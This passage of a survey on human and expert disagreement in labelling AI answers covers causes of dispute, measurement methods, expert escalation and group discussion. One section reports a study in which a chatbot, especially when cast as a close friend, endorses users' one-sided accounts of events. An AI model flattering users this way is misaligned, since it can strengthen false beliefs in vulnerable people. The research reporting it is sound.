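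Sometimes the evidence conflicts. If a chatbot says that a daily glass of wine protects the heart, specialists who have read the same studies may disagree about which ones count. Deroover, Knight and colleagues (2022) point out in *Why do experts disagree?* that wine contains other compounds besides alcohol and that people often drink it in moderation with food, so it is unclear how far studies of alcohol in general apply. For *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five medical experts checked five claims against the same research abstracts, and their agreement stayed low even after several rounds of improvements to the task. All five experts said that no abstract was relevant to three of the claims, and they gave the same answer in five of their ten verdicts on the other two. Experts can therefore agree that the evidence in front of them is insufficient, but they need a wider search or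 new research to go further.

The last cause is a difference in values or taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One AI answer is 356 words long and the other is 53, and a jeweller's expertise doesn't settle which length is better. The researchers classified disputes between raters from two large collections of human comparisons between AI answers. Length played a part in 38% of the disputes in one collection and 44% in the other, while errors played a part in only 14% and 24%. Unless the researchers overlooked errors, a perfect fact-checker would have found nothing to correct in 86% of the disputes in the first collection and 76% in the second.

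| Cause | What removes it | What an expert adds |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | More raters, or a second look | No more than any careful reader |
| Missing context | The missing facts | Knowledge of which facts to ask for |
| Missing skill | An expert, or enough training | The answer |
| Unclear rule or definition | A clearer rule | A professional definition, if one exists and suits the task |
| Conflicting evidence | New research, or nothing for now | A judgment of how strong the evidence is |
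| Differing values | Nothing | Correction of factual mistakes behind the values |

One item can have several causes. The ibuprofen answer, for example, involves both missing skill and missing context.

The wrong remedy for disagreement wastes money and can be unfair to raters. Harvey and colleagues cite evidence that managers of labelling projects often treat every low-agreement label as an error, and reject the work of large numbers of raters without paying them. If the instructions were unclear, the replacement raters will disagree too.

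### Why experts disagree with each other

An evaluator who escalates an item to two experts may get two different labels. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) summarises older accounts of why experts disagree, including one by Mumpower and Stewart (1996), who attribute disagreement to the experts themselves (incompetence, corruption or ideology), to missing information, or to different ways of defining the problem.

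Different causes of disagreement call for different responses. The evaluator can replace an incompetent doctor, or give both doctors the kidney results if they lack them. But one doctor may be asking whether the advice is safe for most patients, and the other whether it is safe for everyone who might read it. Both can then be right, and consulting more doctors will only show how common each interpretation of the question is.

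Garbayo (2014) separates verbal disagreement, in which people misunderstand each other's terms, from legitimate disagreement, in which they interpret the same evidence differently. If one doctor labels the ibuprofen answer "unsafe" and another "safe with monitoring", but both would tell the user to have a kidney test first, the disagreement is largely verbal and better labels would remove it.

Deroover and colleagues describe a related problem. The claims "coffee is bad for your heart" and "coffee prevents type 2 diabetes" are compatible but leave a reader unsure whether to drink coffee. Two experts could accept both and still disagree about whether a chatbot should call coffee healthy.

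Deroover and colleagues compiled ten causes of expert disagreement from the literature and interviews with experts. Two concern the expert: competence and motivation. Four concern the information: the type of evidence, access to it, vagueness about the supposed cause, and vagueness about the outcome. The remaining four are doubt about whether the expert's field is the relevant one, different judgments about how to structure the problem, randomness in the world, and knowledge that is still changing. They note that lay people tend to explain expert disputes with a much narrower set of reasons, often about credibility. An evaluator who does the same might dismiss a good doctor when the disagreement was due to a flawed question.

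*From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) compares several schemes for classifying disagreement among ordinary raters and finds that their broad categories overlap heavily, while the finer ones depend on the task. A common scheme, which *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* takes from Aroyo and Welty, divides the sources of disagreement into the task, the input and the rater. The rater category includes experience, demographics and mood. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), on online toxicity, also groups differences between raters together, and adds "true" randomness as a separate cause. A single category for rater differences is too broad for deciding which disagreements to escalate to an expert, because an expert can make up for a rater's inexperience but not for the rater's attitudes.

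### Measuring doubt and disagreement separately

An evaluator needs to identify the cause of a disagreement to choose the right remedy. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tested a method that asks each rater for a range of acceptable scores instead of a single score. A wide range means the rater is unsure, while narrow ranges in different parts of the scale mean the raters are each fairly sure but disagree.

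An item's ambiguity score is the average width of its ranges, on a scale of length 1. Wide ranges overlap more often by chance, so the disagreement score corrects for this. For each pair of raters, Chen and Zhang take the share of one person's range that the other's range covers, then subtract the width of the other's range, which is the share expected if that range were placed at random. They add up these differences for each rater, average the totals across raters and reverse the sign.

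For example, one rater marks 0.2 to 0.4 and another marks 0.3 to 0.7. The ambiguity score is 0.3. The second range covers half of the first, which is 0.1 more than chance, and the first covers a quarter of the second, which is 0.05 more than chance. The disagreement score is therefore −0.075, which means the raters agree slightly. If the second rater had marked 0.5 to 0.9, the ranges would not overlap. Ambiguity would still be 0.3, but disagreement would rise to 0.3.

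Items with high ambiguity then get more context. A small group discusses items with high disagreement and writes a general guideline for later raters.

Chen and Zhang tried this by having crowd workers rate 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages for toxicity. For each task, separate groups of 25 workers rated the items with no help, with context, or with guidelines. The context for a word pair was a sentence using each word, and for a comment it was the earlier comment it replied to. Another 40 workers held the discussions, which produced six guidelines on similarity and five on toxicity. One guideline was that opposites such as light and dark are similar, and another was that statements about policies, not people, aren't toxic.

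| Task | Fall in ambiguity with context, most ambiguous tenth of items | Fall in disagreement with guidelines, most disputed tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Word similarity | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Toxicity | 25.7% | 11.2% |

All four falls were statistically significant, but a tenth of 50 is only five items. Extreme scores also tend to fall on a second measurement even when nothing has changed. That is unlikely to fully explain the falls, because the other remedy produced no significant fall on the same items. On the most disputed word pairs, the guidelines increased ambiguity, perhaps because they gave raters more to consider.

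The remedies worked less well when Chen and Zhang applied them to every item. Context reduced average ambiguity in both tasks, but disagreement rose by 2.06% for word similarity and 3.54% for toxicity, though neither rise met their threshold for significance. Guidelines had no significant effect on ambiguity or disagreement. Chen and Zhang then used the same data to simulate a targeted policy, with context for the most ambiguous tenth of items, guidelines for the most disputed tenth of those left, and the original ratings for the rest. Average ambiguity and disagreement fell in both tasks, but not significantly. The experiment gives fair evidence that the two remedies address different problems, but only weak evidence that choosing between them item by item helps.

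Context can also create doubt. Raters became less sure how similar "bank" and "money" are after reading "He sat on the bank of the river". Chen and Zhang regard this as a real increase in uncertainty that an evaluator would want to know about, since the raters had probably been thinking of a financial bank until then.

All the raters were crowd workers, so the experiment didn't test experts. The two scores also wouldn't reliably identify the items that need an expert. A rater who can't program might give the password code a wide range, and the method would then supply context that they couldn't use. If several such raters were confident that the code was fine, both scores would be low.

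### Discovery, convention and authority

A doctor may settle a dispute among lay raters by discovering a fact, by applying a convention or by having the authority to decide, so a doctor's label that ends the dispute doesn't prove that the lay raters had missed a fact.

In a discovery, the label rests on a fact about the case that other people can check. The doctor points to a textbook warning about the two drugs, and the raters who voted "safe" can see they were wrong. Experts can learn this way too. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) describes how a fact checker and a medical expert reviewed possible errors in medical text. In one case the medical expert saw no error at first, then read comments on the case and changed the verdict.

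A convention is a line that a profession has drawn. Suppose a chatbot tells a parent that 37.9 °C is not a fever. Lay raters disagree about whether this is correct, but paediatricians agree with the chatbot because they usually define a fever as 38 °C or above. The lay raters may still have understood the child's condition. If paediatricians had drawn the line at 37.8 °C, the chatbot's answer would be wrong. The raters lacked the relevant fact if they were asked whether the chatbot follows medical usage, but the cut-off alone doesn't settle the answer if they were asked whether the parent should worry.

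Another case in *Beyond Majority Vote* depended on the definition of "error". Both reviewers decided that a concern about missing information did not establish a factual error. A lay rater who counted the omission as an error might have known everything the reviewers knew but defined "error" more broadly.

An expert can also settle an item simply because the expert's ruling is final. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) concerns an AI system that reasons over the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. When two annotators did not agree on a question, one senior haematologist examined the same records and ruled on it, unless both annotators had abstained. Those rulings became part of the standard for judging the AI. Some may have identified the right answer, since the project had a category for cases in which one annotator had made a minor error or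 omission. But it also had a category for substantively different clinical conclusions, and there a ruling alone doesn't show who was right, because another senior haematologist might have ruled the other way.

Courts are a clearer example of disagreement settled by authority. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) examines cases that divided the judges of the European Court of Human Rights. In some cases the facts are unclear, but in others the law supports more than one reading. The majority's vote decides the case without showing that the dissenting judges missed anything.

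An evaluator could find out which of these has happened by showing the original raters the expert's reason without saying who gave it. Raters who missed a fact should withdraw their labels once they have checked it. Raters who used a different definition would probably accept the expert's label only under the expert's definition. If the expert has no reason beyond professional judgment, the raters have little cause to change their minds, and the evaluator should ask a second expert before calling the item resolved.

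### The perspectivist objection

Some researchers object to ever replacing a split vote with an expert's label. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) summarises the position of perspectivists such as Cabitza and colleagues, who want datasets to preserve disagreement as information. An evaluator who calls one group "the experts" treats that group's outlook as the truth. The dataset then loses other outlooks that may be equally legitimate, and so does any AI model that learns from it.

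Jafari and colleagues show that this can happen within a profession. Three psychiatrists rated AI answers about mental health, and their agreement was poor. In interviews, one emphasized safety, another keeping the user engaged, and the third the user's culture. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings erases the clinical philosophies behind them. Hiring only one of the psychiatrists would hide the problem, because there would be no other ratings to compare.

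The usual reply is that the objection applies to questions of value, not questions of fact. If half the lay raters believe that a dangerous drug combination is harmless, keeping their votes as a "perspective" preserves a mistake that could injure someone. This seems right, but experts often answer both kinds of question with one label. A doctor who calls the ibuprofen answer "unsafe" may mean that one user in a thousand will suffer kidney damage and that this is too many. Medical training supports the doctor's estimate of the risk, but it gives the doctor much less authority over how much risk a patient should accept for pain relief.

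The reply is also weaker when nobody can check the facts. Whether an AI answer makes a suicidal user safer is a factual question, but the psychiatrists saw only text and never learned what happened to any user. This makes it hard to separate their values from their predictions, and neither a majority of psychiatrists nor a single senior one can settle the question by discovering the answer.

Almost every item in toxicity rating mixes facts and values. For example, an AI moderation system may flag a comment that contains a slur. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* notes that members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur, so a rater needs to know who wrote the comment to judge whether it is hate speech. The author's identity is a fact, and so is how the group uses the word. The best expert on that usage may be a member of the group with no professional training. Linguists who didn't know the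 usage could agree unanimously and be wrong, so the danger that perspectivists warn about exists even for this factual question.

Even when everyone knows who wrote the comment and what it meant, some people will still find the word unacceptable in public. No expert can correct them, because they haven't made a factual mistake.

The available evidence suggests that both parts matter. In Chen and Zhang's experiment, context made raters surer about the most ambiguous comments, but guidelines reduced disagreement over toxicity only half as much as they did disagreement over word similarity. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), Sandri and colleagues sorted disagreements about offensive language into sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found that subjectivity was the most common.

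*ToxiREX* (2026) adds that many apparent disagreements about toxic comments come from annotators' errors or from different answers that they accept as equally correct. Its annotators answered several questions about each comment and then reviewed their differences. Their answers were at first identical on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they had corrected errors and set aside the cases with equally correct answers, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, usually because the annotators had interpreted the comment differently, and they generally recognised the other interpretation as valid.

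An evaluator can respect both the objection and the reply by separating what the comment meant from whether the platform should allow it. Someone who knows the community can answer the first question, and their answer should replace lay guesses. For the second, the evaluator can keep the full spread of votes or apply a published rule.

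## What happens when experts judge the items that divide the crowd

Knowing why raters disagree helps an evaluator see when an expert could help. To find out how often experts do help, researchers have to give the same items to a crowd and to several experts, ask everyone to judge alone, and compare the labels item by item.

### Four cases

On any item the crowd either agrees or splits, and so do the experts, which gives four cases.

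| Crowd | Experts | Example | What an expert adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agree | A chatbot tells a user with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance | Usually nothing |
| Splits | Agree | A chatbot says that 37.9 °C is not a fever | An answer |
| Splits | Split | A chatbot says that a daily glass of wine protects the heart | An account of what is in dispute |
| Agrees | Split | An answer about painkillers looks harmless but involves a possible drug interaction | A warning that the question is harder than it looks |

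The first row includes "usually" because two groups can each agree internally and still choose opposite labels. If every lay rater calls a herbal remedy safe and every doctor calls it dangerous, there is no disagreement within either group to measure.

An evaluator who plans to escalate split votes to experts needs to know what share of them belong in the second row, where the crowd splits but the experts agree. The crowd's disagreement on such an item is expert-resolvable if the experts judged independently and have a good reason for the label they share.

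You can't tell from either group's overall kappa what share of the items that divide the crowd the experts would agree on. Suppose the crowd splits on 40 of 100 chatbot answers and the experts split on 20. If all 20 of the experts' splits are among the crowd's 40, escalating those 40 to the experts settles 20 of them. If the experts' splits are all among the other 60 answers, escalation settles all 40. Both kappas are the same in either case, because each depends only on the labels within one group.

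### Finding planted errors

The gap between crowd workers and better-qualified raters can be very large. For *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) needed people to check long summaries against their sources. They tested candidates on summaries of science fiction stories averaging about 5,000 words. Candidates judged whether the story supported each highlighted clause. The researchers had falsified half the clauses by swapping a name or adding a negation, so a guesser would be right half the time.

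The workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, all held the site's "Master" qualification and had approval ratings of at least 90%. They scored 62%, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience scored 90%, with a kappa of 0.71.

The freelancers are the better choice for items like these. But we can't learn much from this result about ambiguous items, because the researchers planted the errors, so every clause had a right answer. We can't learn much about specialist knowledge either, because everything a rater needed was in the story. The freelancers' main advantage may have been that they read it properly, so they probably removed carelessness, which is one of the six causes of a split vote.

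Krishna and colleagues hired the six freelancers who scored at least 85% on the screening test and gave them summaries without planted errors, some written by AI models and some by people. Three raters judged each clause, and those who judged the clauses about biomedical articles had experience reading such articles. Even with the source in front of them, all three agreed on only 82% of clauses about the stories and 74% of the biomedical ones, though random answers would have produced 25% agreement.

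### Political texts that divide several groups

Much better evidence about individual items comes from political science. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published studies, such as whether a speech at the United Nations treats climate change as a security issue, and drew 100 texts per study. The three, all PhD students trained in political science, labelled every text from written instructions (a "codebook"), without discussing hard cases or looking anything up. Thirteen language models did the same.

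They also recruited 165 crowd workers, each of whom labelled 20 texts from one study, the ten on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least.

The crowd tended to split on the same texts as the three coders. Nakamura and colleagues measured the crowd's disagreement with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of "yes" votes. It runs from 0 for a unanimous vote to 0.5 for an even split. The crowd's average was 0.27 (equivalent to a vote of about 84–16) on the 172 texts where the coders were unanimous and 0.37 (about 75–25) on the 108 where they weren't.

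The difference is statistically clear, but the first number matters just as much. All three coders often gave the same label to texts that had divided the crowd. Some of that agreement is luck, since three people tossing coins will all match a quarter of the time. Still, many of the crowd's disagreements seem to be ones that more careful or better-trained readers wouldn't have.

Crowd workers also agreed with the coders less than the models did. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.199 between a crowd worker and a coder across the 14 tasks, compared with 0.329 between a model and a coder. The models were closer to the coders in 11 of the tasks. Both averages are low partly because the researchers deliberately included many contested texts.

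Nakamura and colleagues conclude that crowds, coders and models struggle with the same texts because the texts and the codebooks are ambiguous. But the three coders weren't specialists in all 14 subjects, so their disagreements could also have come from a lack of knowledge. To check, the team recruited five political science PhDs who worked or published on the subject they were labelling. Two labelled the texts on climate security, and three labelled World Bank loan conditions that might or might not concern fiscal policy. Each labelled the same 20 texts as the crowd. The table shows how often two members of the same group gave the same label.

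| Group | Texts on which models agreed most | Texts on which models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Subject specialists | 93% | 60% |
| PhD-student coders | 93% | 60% |
| Language models | 99% | 57% |
| Crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

The crowd disagreed about equally over both sets of texts. The specialists settled nearly all of the first set, but agreed on the second only slightly more often than they would have by chance. An evaluator with only the crowd's votes could not have told which set was worth sending to a specialist.

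Specialist knowledge doesn't explain the result on the first set either, because the PhD students did just as well without it. Those texts apparently required careful reading and some practice with academic categories, and people with those skills are easier to find than experts on climate security.

One of the texts that Nakamura and colleagues list as ambiguous shows why a specialist may not help. In it, a country has halved the fees for registering a business or transferring commercial property. This could count as fiscal policy because the fees are government revenue, or it could fall outside fiscal policy because the stated purpose is to reduce administrative costs. As with "Berlin decided", only the people who wrote the instructions can say which reading they want.

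The specialist test covered only 20 texts in each column, from two tasks. The researchers chose the texts by how much the models disagreed, which is one possible way to decide what to escalate, so the percentages don't describe an ordinary sample. The evidence is still unusually direct, because the crowd and the specialists judged the same texts under the same instructions.

### Clearer instructions and more training

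If the instructions are causing the disagreement, rewriting them should reduce it without any expert. Nakamura and colleagues tried this on a task in which the three coders judged whether advice to US leaders during Cold War crises concerned political or military matters. Their alpha had been only 0.27. The new codebook had clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When the coders labelled the texts again, their alpha rose to 0.64.

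Some of that rise may not be due to the wording. The coders had written the new rules and had seen the texts before, so they may have come to share interpretations that aren't in the codebook. The crowd provides a cleaner test, because ten workers used the old codebook and a different twelve used the new one on the same 20 texts. Gini impurity fell from 0.42 to 0.29, and alpha among the workers rose from 0.05 to 0.36.

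The workers' agreement with the coders rose less, from 60% to 66%, which wasn't a statistically significant change. The new rules clearly made the workers more consistent with one another, but it is less certain that the workers adopted the reading the coders intended. Two of the weaker models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, agreed with the coders less under the longer instructions.

Detailed instructions don't guarantee agreement among experts. In one study that Nakamura and colleagues re-examined, six expert coders used the original researchers' codebook to sort sentences from British party manifestos into economic policy, social policy or neither. Their average alpha was 0.45. In another, four coders looked for nostalgia in European manifestos and reached an alpha of 0.56.

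Training can also fail to produce agreement. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, taught 24 linguistics students a theory of evaluative language over a semester, with practice in class and at home. Pairs of students then labelled sentences from TED talks by whether the speaker was expressing a feeling, judging a person's behaviour or assessing a thing. Alpha varied with the subject of the talk and the category, but it never rose above 0.54 and was sometimes slightly below zero, which is worse than chance.

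One pair of students disagreed about the sentence "I think it's been a weird 100 years." One read it as an assessment of a thing, the century, and the other as a judgment of behaviour, presumably because people usually call other people weird. Imamovic and colleagues favour the first reading but grant that the speaker may also be implying the second. Their guidelines didn't specify whether to label the explicit meaning or the implied one, so even a student who recognised both had no rule for choosing.

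They also blame fatigue, uneven English (none of the students was a native speaker) and the lack of discussion rounds between the annotators. Without an untrained comparison group, we can't tell how much the semester helped, and the students were far from experts. But the experiment does show that people can learn the same theory from the same teacher and still apply it differently, which is a reason to test a group's agreement before treating their training as a qualification.

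### Other comparisons of the same items

*Observational Equivalence* concerns political categories, and the balance between the four cases may differ in other domains. In a hate speech comparison for *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a domain expert relabelled 120 TikTok comments as anti-immigrant or not, without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 78 of the 81 comments with unanimous crowd labels (96%) and 28 of the 39 with split labels (72%).

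So the expert's disagreements with the crowd were concentrated in the comments that split the crowd. But without a second expert's labels for comparison, we can't tell whether experts could settle the 39 split comments. The expert could have reached 72% agreement with the majority through sound judgment or partly by guessing.

*Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Dataset Labeling* (2023) compared a crowd with several experts at classifying B-lines, bright vertical streaks that can be a sign of fluid in the lungs, in short ultrasound clips. Each clip's crowd label combined an average of 41 opinions. Clips that divided the crowd also tended to divide the experts, with a correlation of 0.70 between the two groups' levels of agreement. Expert agreement was 89% on clips the crowd labeled correctly and 60% on clips it labeled incorrectly.

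The second comparison is less informative than it looks because "right" means matching the experts' consensus. When a clip divides the experts, that consensus could easily have gone the other way, so the crowd is more likely to differ from it even if the crowd is no worse at reading such clips. The correlation avoids this problem because it compares agreement within each group and uses no reference label. It suggests that the hardest clips are often hard for everybody, and that an evaluator who escalates the most divided crowd votes will send the experts many items that divide them too.

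Experts can also be as divided as the crowd across a whole task. *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024) compares lay people and domain experts who decided whether medical claims were supported or couldn't be verified. Agreement (kappa) was 0.24 among the lay raters and 0.22 among the experts. But the experts' combined verdicts matched those of the project's own trained annotators somewhat better than the lay raters' combined verdicts did. The raters worked anonymously online, where quality varies, so some of the experts may have been careless.

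In a study by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists disagreed over AI answers about mental health. The paper cites earlier work by Gordon and colleagues as finding that expert labels often fail to resolve crowd disagreements and add new ones based on professional perspective. The ultrasound clips and the specialists' labels on contested political texts are consistent with the first part of that claim. But on the other political texts, specialists agreed 93% of the time and the crowd only 60%, so the first part doesn't hold in general.

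### When the crowd misses a problem

A whole crowd can miss a problem, as with the dangerous painkiller answers. Among the TikTok comments, the expert disagreed with a unanimous crowd on three of 81, or about 4%. But judging whether a comment is hostile to immigrants takes little technical knowledge, and whole crowds may be wrong more often when a danger is hard to see.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, looked for such a danger in emotional support from chatbots. They had a version of GPT-5.6 answer Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The researchers especially wanted to know whether an answer endorsed the user's version of events, for example by stating as fact that an absent friend "clearly" didn't respect them.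 Such an answer can sound kind while strengthening a belief that may be false.

Two raters from a university counselling programme checked 60 answers for nine kinds of behaviour, three of which counted as endorsement. Ninety-four lay adults judged the same answers using a simplified version of the checklist, with about three people judging each answer. Both trained raters marked endorsement in 30 instances, and the lay majority caught 18 of those (60%). With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%.

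The lay raters weren't marking at random. When both trained raters said a form of endorsement was absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. The lay majority also caught 86% of soothing behaviour, such as naming the user's feelings, though with more false alarms. Endorsement seems harder to notice than soothing behaviour.

Helpfulness ratings didn't reveal the problem either. Lay raters scored the friend's and the therapist's answers almost the same, with averages of 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Yet two AI judges found considerably more endorsement from the friend in the full set of nearly 9,000 answers.

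The majority of three lay raters missed 12 of the 30 instances, but some of those votes may have been two to one, and an evaluator who escalates every split vote would have caught them. The published figures are only for majorities, so the number of unanimous misses has to be estimated. If each lay rater had the same chance of noticing each instance, a 60% success rate for the majority implies about 57% for an individual. All three would then miss an instance 8% of the time, or two or three of the 30, and the other nine or ten misses would be split votes. The real number of unanimous misses is probably higher, because some instances are surely subtler than others, but the 40% miss rate shouldn't be read as the share of problems that a crowd misses unanimously.

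The trained raters are also an imperfect standard. Their kappa was 0.80 for soothing but only 0.40 for endorsement, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The count of 30 includes only the instances that both raters marked. Chi and colleagues point out that endorsement can be appropriate, for instance when someone really has suffered unfair treatment. A lay rater who found the friend's answer helpful wasn't necessarily wrong, even if the answer contained something a counsellor would want to examine.

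Crowds can also reward answers that are plainly wrong. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, grammar and number of factual errors. One deliberately bad answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Raters compared the answers in pairs, and Wu and Aji converted the raters' choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess that here gives higher numbers to answers that win more often.

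| Answer | Crowd's rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Long, with several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Short and correct | 970 | 1029 |

By the Elo formula, the crowd would favour the long, wrong answer in about 58% of direct comparisons, while the experts would favour the short, correct one in about 69%, counting a tie as half a win. Agreement between the crowd and the experts was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.08). When Wu and Aji asked crowd workers about accuracy alone, short answers with major errors still scored almost as well as short correct ones (955 against 963).

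The "experts" were 20 people with a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and Wu and Aji had removed questions that needed special expertise. So the experiment compares hurried lay raters with educated ones who checked facts more carefully. The experts also judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. The crowd's 58% preference was far from unanimous. Each comparison received roughly one crowd judgment, with 377 workers making about 14 each, so the results can't show which pairs would have split a larger group.

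A fourth comparison is between the expert majority and the crowd majority. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two majorities chose opposite winners in 9.2% of the pairs of AI answers in the MultiPref collection. A broader measure of divergence between them was about 50% whether the models were close in quality or far apart, which suggests that an evaluator who sent only close contests to experts would miss many of the divergences.

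The reversals cancelled out, so they did not change the ranking of the six models. The crowd's labels could therefore have been used to choose a model, but someone deciding whether a particular answer is good enough to show a patient could not rely on that cancellation. The unchanged ranking is also only weak evidence, because a ranking of six models has few places where it could change.

### Why two agreeing experts prove little

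Most of these comparisons treat agreement between two or three experts as a sign that an item has an answer. That is risky because experts who are guessing also agree often.

Suppose 60% of the items that split a crowd are settled, meaning that they have a right answer and each expert finds it 95% of the time. The other 40% are open, and each expert's label is a coin toss. All experts judge independently. Two experts then agree on a settled item with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and on an open item with probability 0.5. Over all the contested items they agree on

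0.6 × 0.905 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.743

or 74%. Of the items on which they agree, the share that is truly settled is 0.543 / 0.743, or 73%. Before anyone consulted an expert, the chance that a contested item was settled was already 60%. Two matching expert opinions have raised it by only 13 percentage points, and more than a quarter of the items that now look resolved are still open.

Three experts reach a unanimous verdict with probability 0.857 on a settled item and 0.25 on an open one. They are unanimous on 61% of all items, and 84% of those are settled. Larger panels improve the result further but cost more.

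| Experts asked | Items with a unanimous verdict | Share of those that are settled | Share of all settled items that get a unanimous verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 73% | 91% |
| 3 | 61% | 84% | 86% |
| 4 | 54% | 91% | 81% |
| 5 | 49% | 95% | 77% |

The last column falls because each extra expert is another person who might make a mistake. A panel of five that must be unanimous will treat almost a quarter of the settled items as open. If the evaluator accepts one dissenter in five, the panel recognises 98% of the settled items, but only 80% of the accepted verdicts are on settled items. That share is slightly lower than with three unanimous experts, and the evaluator has to pay two more people.

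Treating experts' answers to open items as coin tosses also overstates the evidence from their agreement if they lean the same way on questions nobody can answer. If each expert chooses "unsafe" four times in five out of caution, for example, two of them will agree on 68% of open items. Their agreement would then raise the chance that an item is settled from 60% to only 67%, or to 71% if three experts were unanimous.

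The weakest assumption in the calculation is that experts err independently, with two experts making the same mistake on only one settled item in 400. James warns that experts with similar backgrounds can agree closely while sharing biases. The planted errors weakly suggest shared mistakes. Raters who are right 90% of the time and err independently should have a kappa of about 0.64 when half the clauses are true and half are false. The freelancers' kappa was 0.71, so they may have misjudged the same clauses, though a gap this small could be chance. Because experts with similar backgrounds can share biases, a new expert from a different school or specialty is more useful than another colleague of the first two.

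Two experts per item can still be enough to estimate what share of a batch is settled. On the original assumptions, they agree at a rate of 0.5 + 0.405s, where s is that share. Nakamura and colleagues' specialists agreed on 60% of the texts that divided the models, so s is (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.405, or about a quarter. If the specialists favored one answer four to one on open questions, they would have agreed on 68% of these texts even with none settled, and the estimate would drop to zero. They agreed on 93% of the other texts, slightly more than the 90.5% the formula gives when every text is settled, which suggests that each specialist was right a little more than 95% of the time.

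## Discussion as a test of whether a disagreement can be resolved

Experts who vote separately can agree by luck, and their votes don't show their reasons. An evaluator can learn more by letting raters explain themselves to each other, because whether discussion resolves a dispute may be a clue to its cause. A dispute over a missed detail, such as the wrong rent in the lease summary, should end as soon as one rater points it out. But two raters who define a label differently, as with "Berlin decided", can understand each other and still disagree.

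Discussion, however, can only pool what the raters already know. Suppose three raters judge an item X, and each has some knowledge of their own, K₁, K₂ and K₃. If they shared everything and reasoned perfectly, their remaining doubt about the correct label Y would be H(Y|X, K₁, K₂, K₃). Three people who have never heard of an interaction between ibuprofen and a blood-pressure drug may well end up agreeing, but they won't discover the interaction by talking.

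### Groups of three with one dissenter

In 2018, Schaekermann and colleagues tested which disputes discussion can resolve, using 316 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one task, workers decided whether 40 short Amazon product reviews were sarcastic. Five earlier raters had split three to two on each review. In the other task, workers decided whether a sentence expressed a given relation between a person and a place, such as "Pavarotti died in Modena". This task had official rules, and 25 of its 40 sentences had an official answer.

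The experiment had four stages, which began an hour apart.

1. Each worker labelled ten texts alone, highlighted the evidence and predicted whether other people would disagree.
2. Workers joined groups of three in which exactly one member dissented, and each wrote at least one comment defending their label.
3. After a further round of comments, each worker privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable", and then said what had caused the disagreement.
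4. Workers saw the others' final choices and explained why the dispute had or hadn't ended.

A dispute counted as resolved only if every member of the group ended up choosing the same one of the two original labels. Some workers dropped out, which left 308 of the 418 groups for analysis. In 206 of these, two workers disagreed with a third, and the other 102 had only two workers left, one on each side.

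Schaekermann and colleagues then looked for factors associated with agreement and, where an official answer existed, with *correct* agreement. The table converts their estimates into odds. Each row compares a group in which every member named that row's reason with one in which nobody did. A dash means the statistical procedure left the reason out of the model.

| Reason for the disagreement | Odds that the group agreed | Odds that the agreed label was correct |
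|---|---|---|
| Subjective case | × 0.12 | – |
| Contradictory evidence | × 0.23 | – |
| Fuzzy definition | × 0.23 | – |
| Missing context | – | × 18 |
| Expertise needed | – | × 0.02 |

The middle column fits the idea that discussion removes oversights but not differences of definition or taste. Workers' own accounts fit it too. Some said that other people had pointed out things they had missed, and some said that people simply view sarcasm differently.

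But the workers named these reasons after the discussion. A worker who has just failed to convince two strangers that a review is sarcastic has a motive to call the question subjective, so the reasons may partly be excuses for the outcome. The result doesn't show that an evaluator could have used these reasons to predict whether discussion would resolve a disagreement.

Agreement also didn't depend on whether the task had official rules. Disputes over sarcasm, which has no agreed definition, ended in agreement slightly more often than disputes over the relations, though the difference wasn't significant.

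The last row matters most for deciding when to call an expert. Workers could tick a box to say that somebody with more experience or expertise might understand something about the text that they didn't. Where they ticked it, agreement was more often wrong. Suppose a group has an 80% chance of agreeing on the correct label when nobody ticks the box. By the model's estimate, that chance falls to about 52% if one member in three ticks it. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 23% to just under 80%.

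"Expertise" is also too strong a word for what these workers lacked, which was probably a better grasp of the labelling rules. Still, the two columns together suggest that needing expertise made agreement less reliable without making it detectably less common. An evaluator who sees only the final labels may therefore be unable to distinguish a group that doesn't know enough from one that has worked out the answer.

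### Whether reasons improve the labels

Discussion might improve labels only because people look twice or learn that they are outnumbered. Schaekermann and colleagues tested both explanations. They asked 24 workers to reconsider their labels with no new information. Another 26 saw which workers had agreed and disagreed with them but could not discuss the texts. Neither group's labels were significantly better than the workers' original labels. Labels from workers who discussed the texts were significantly better than the original labels and those from both other groups.

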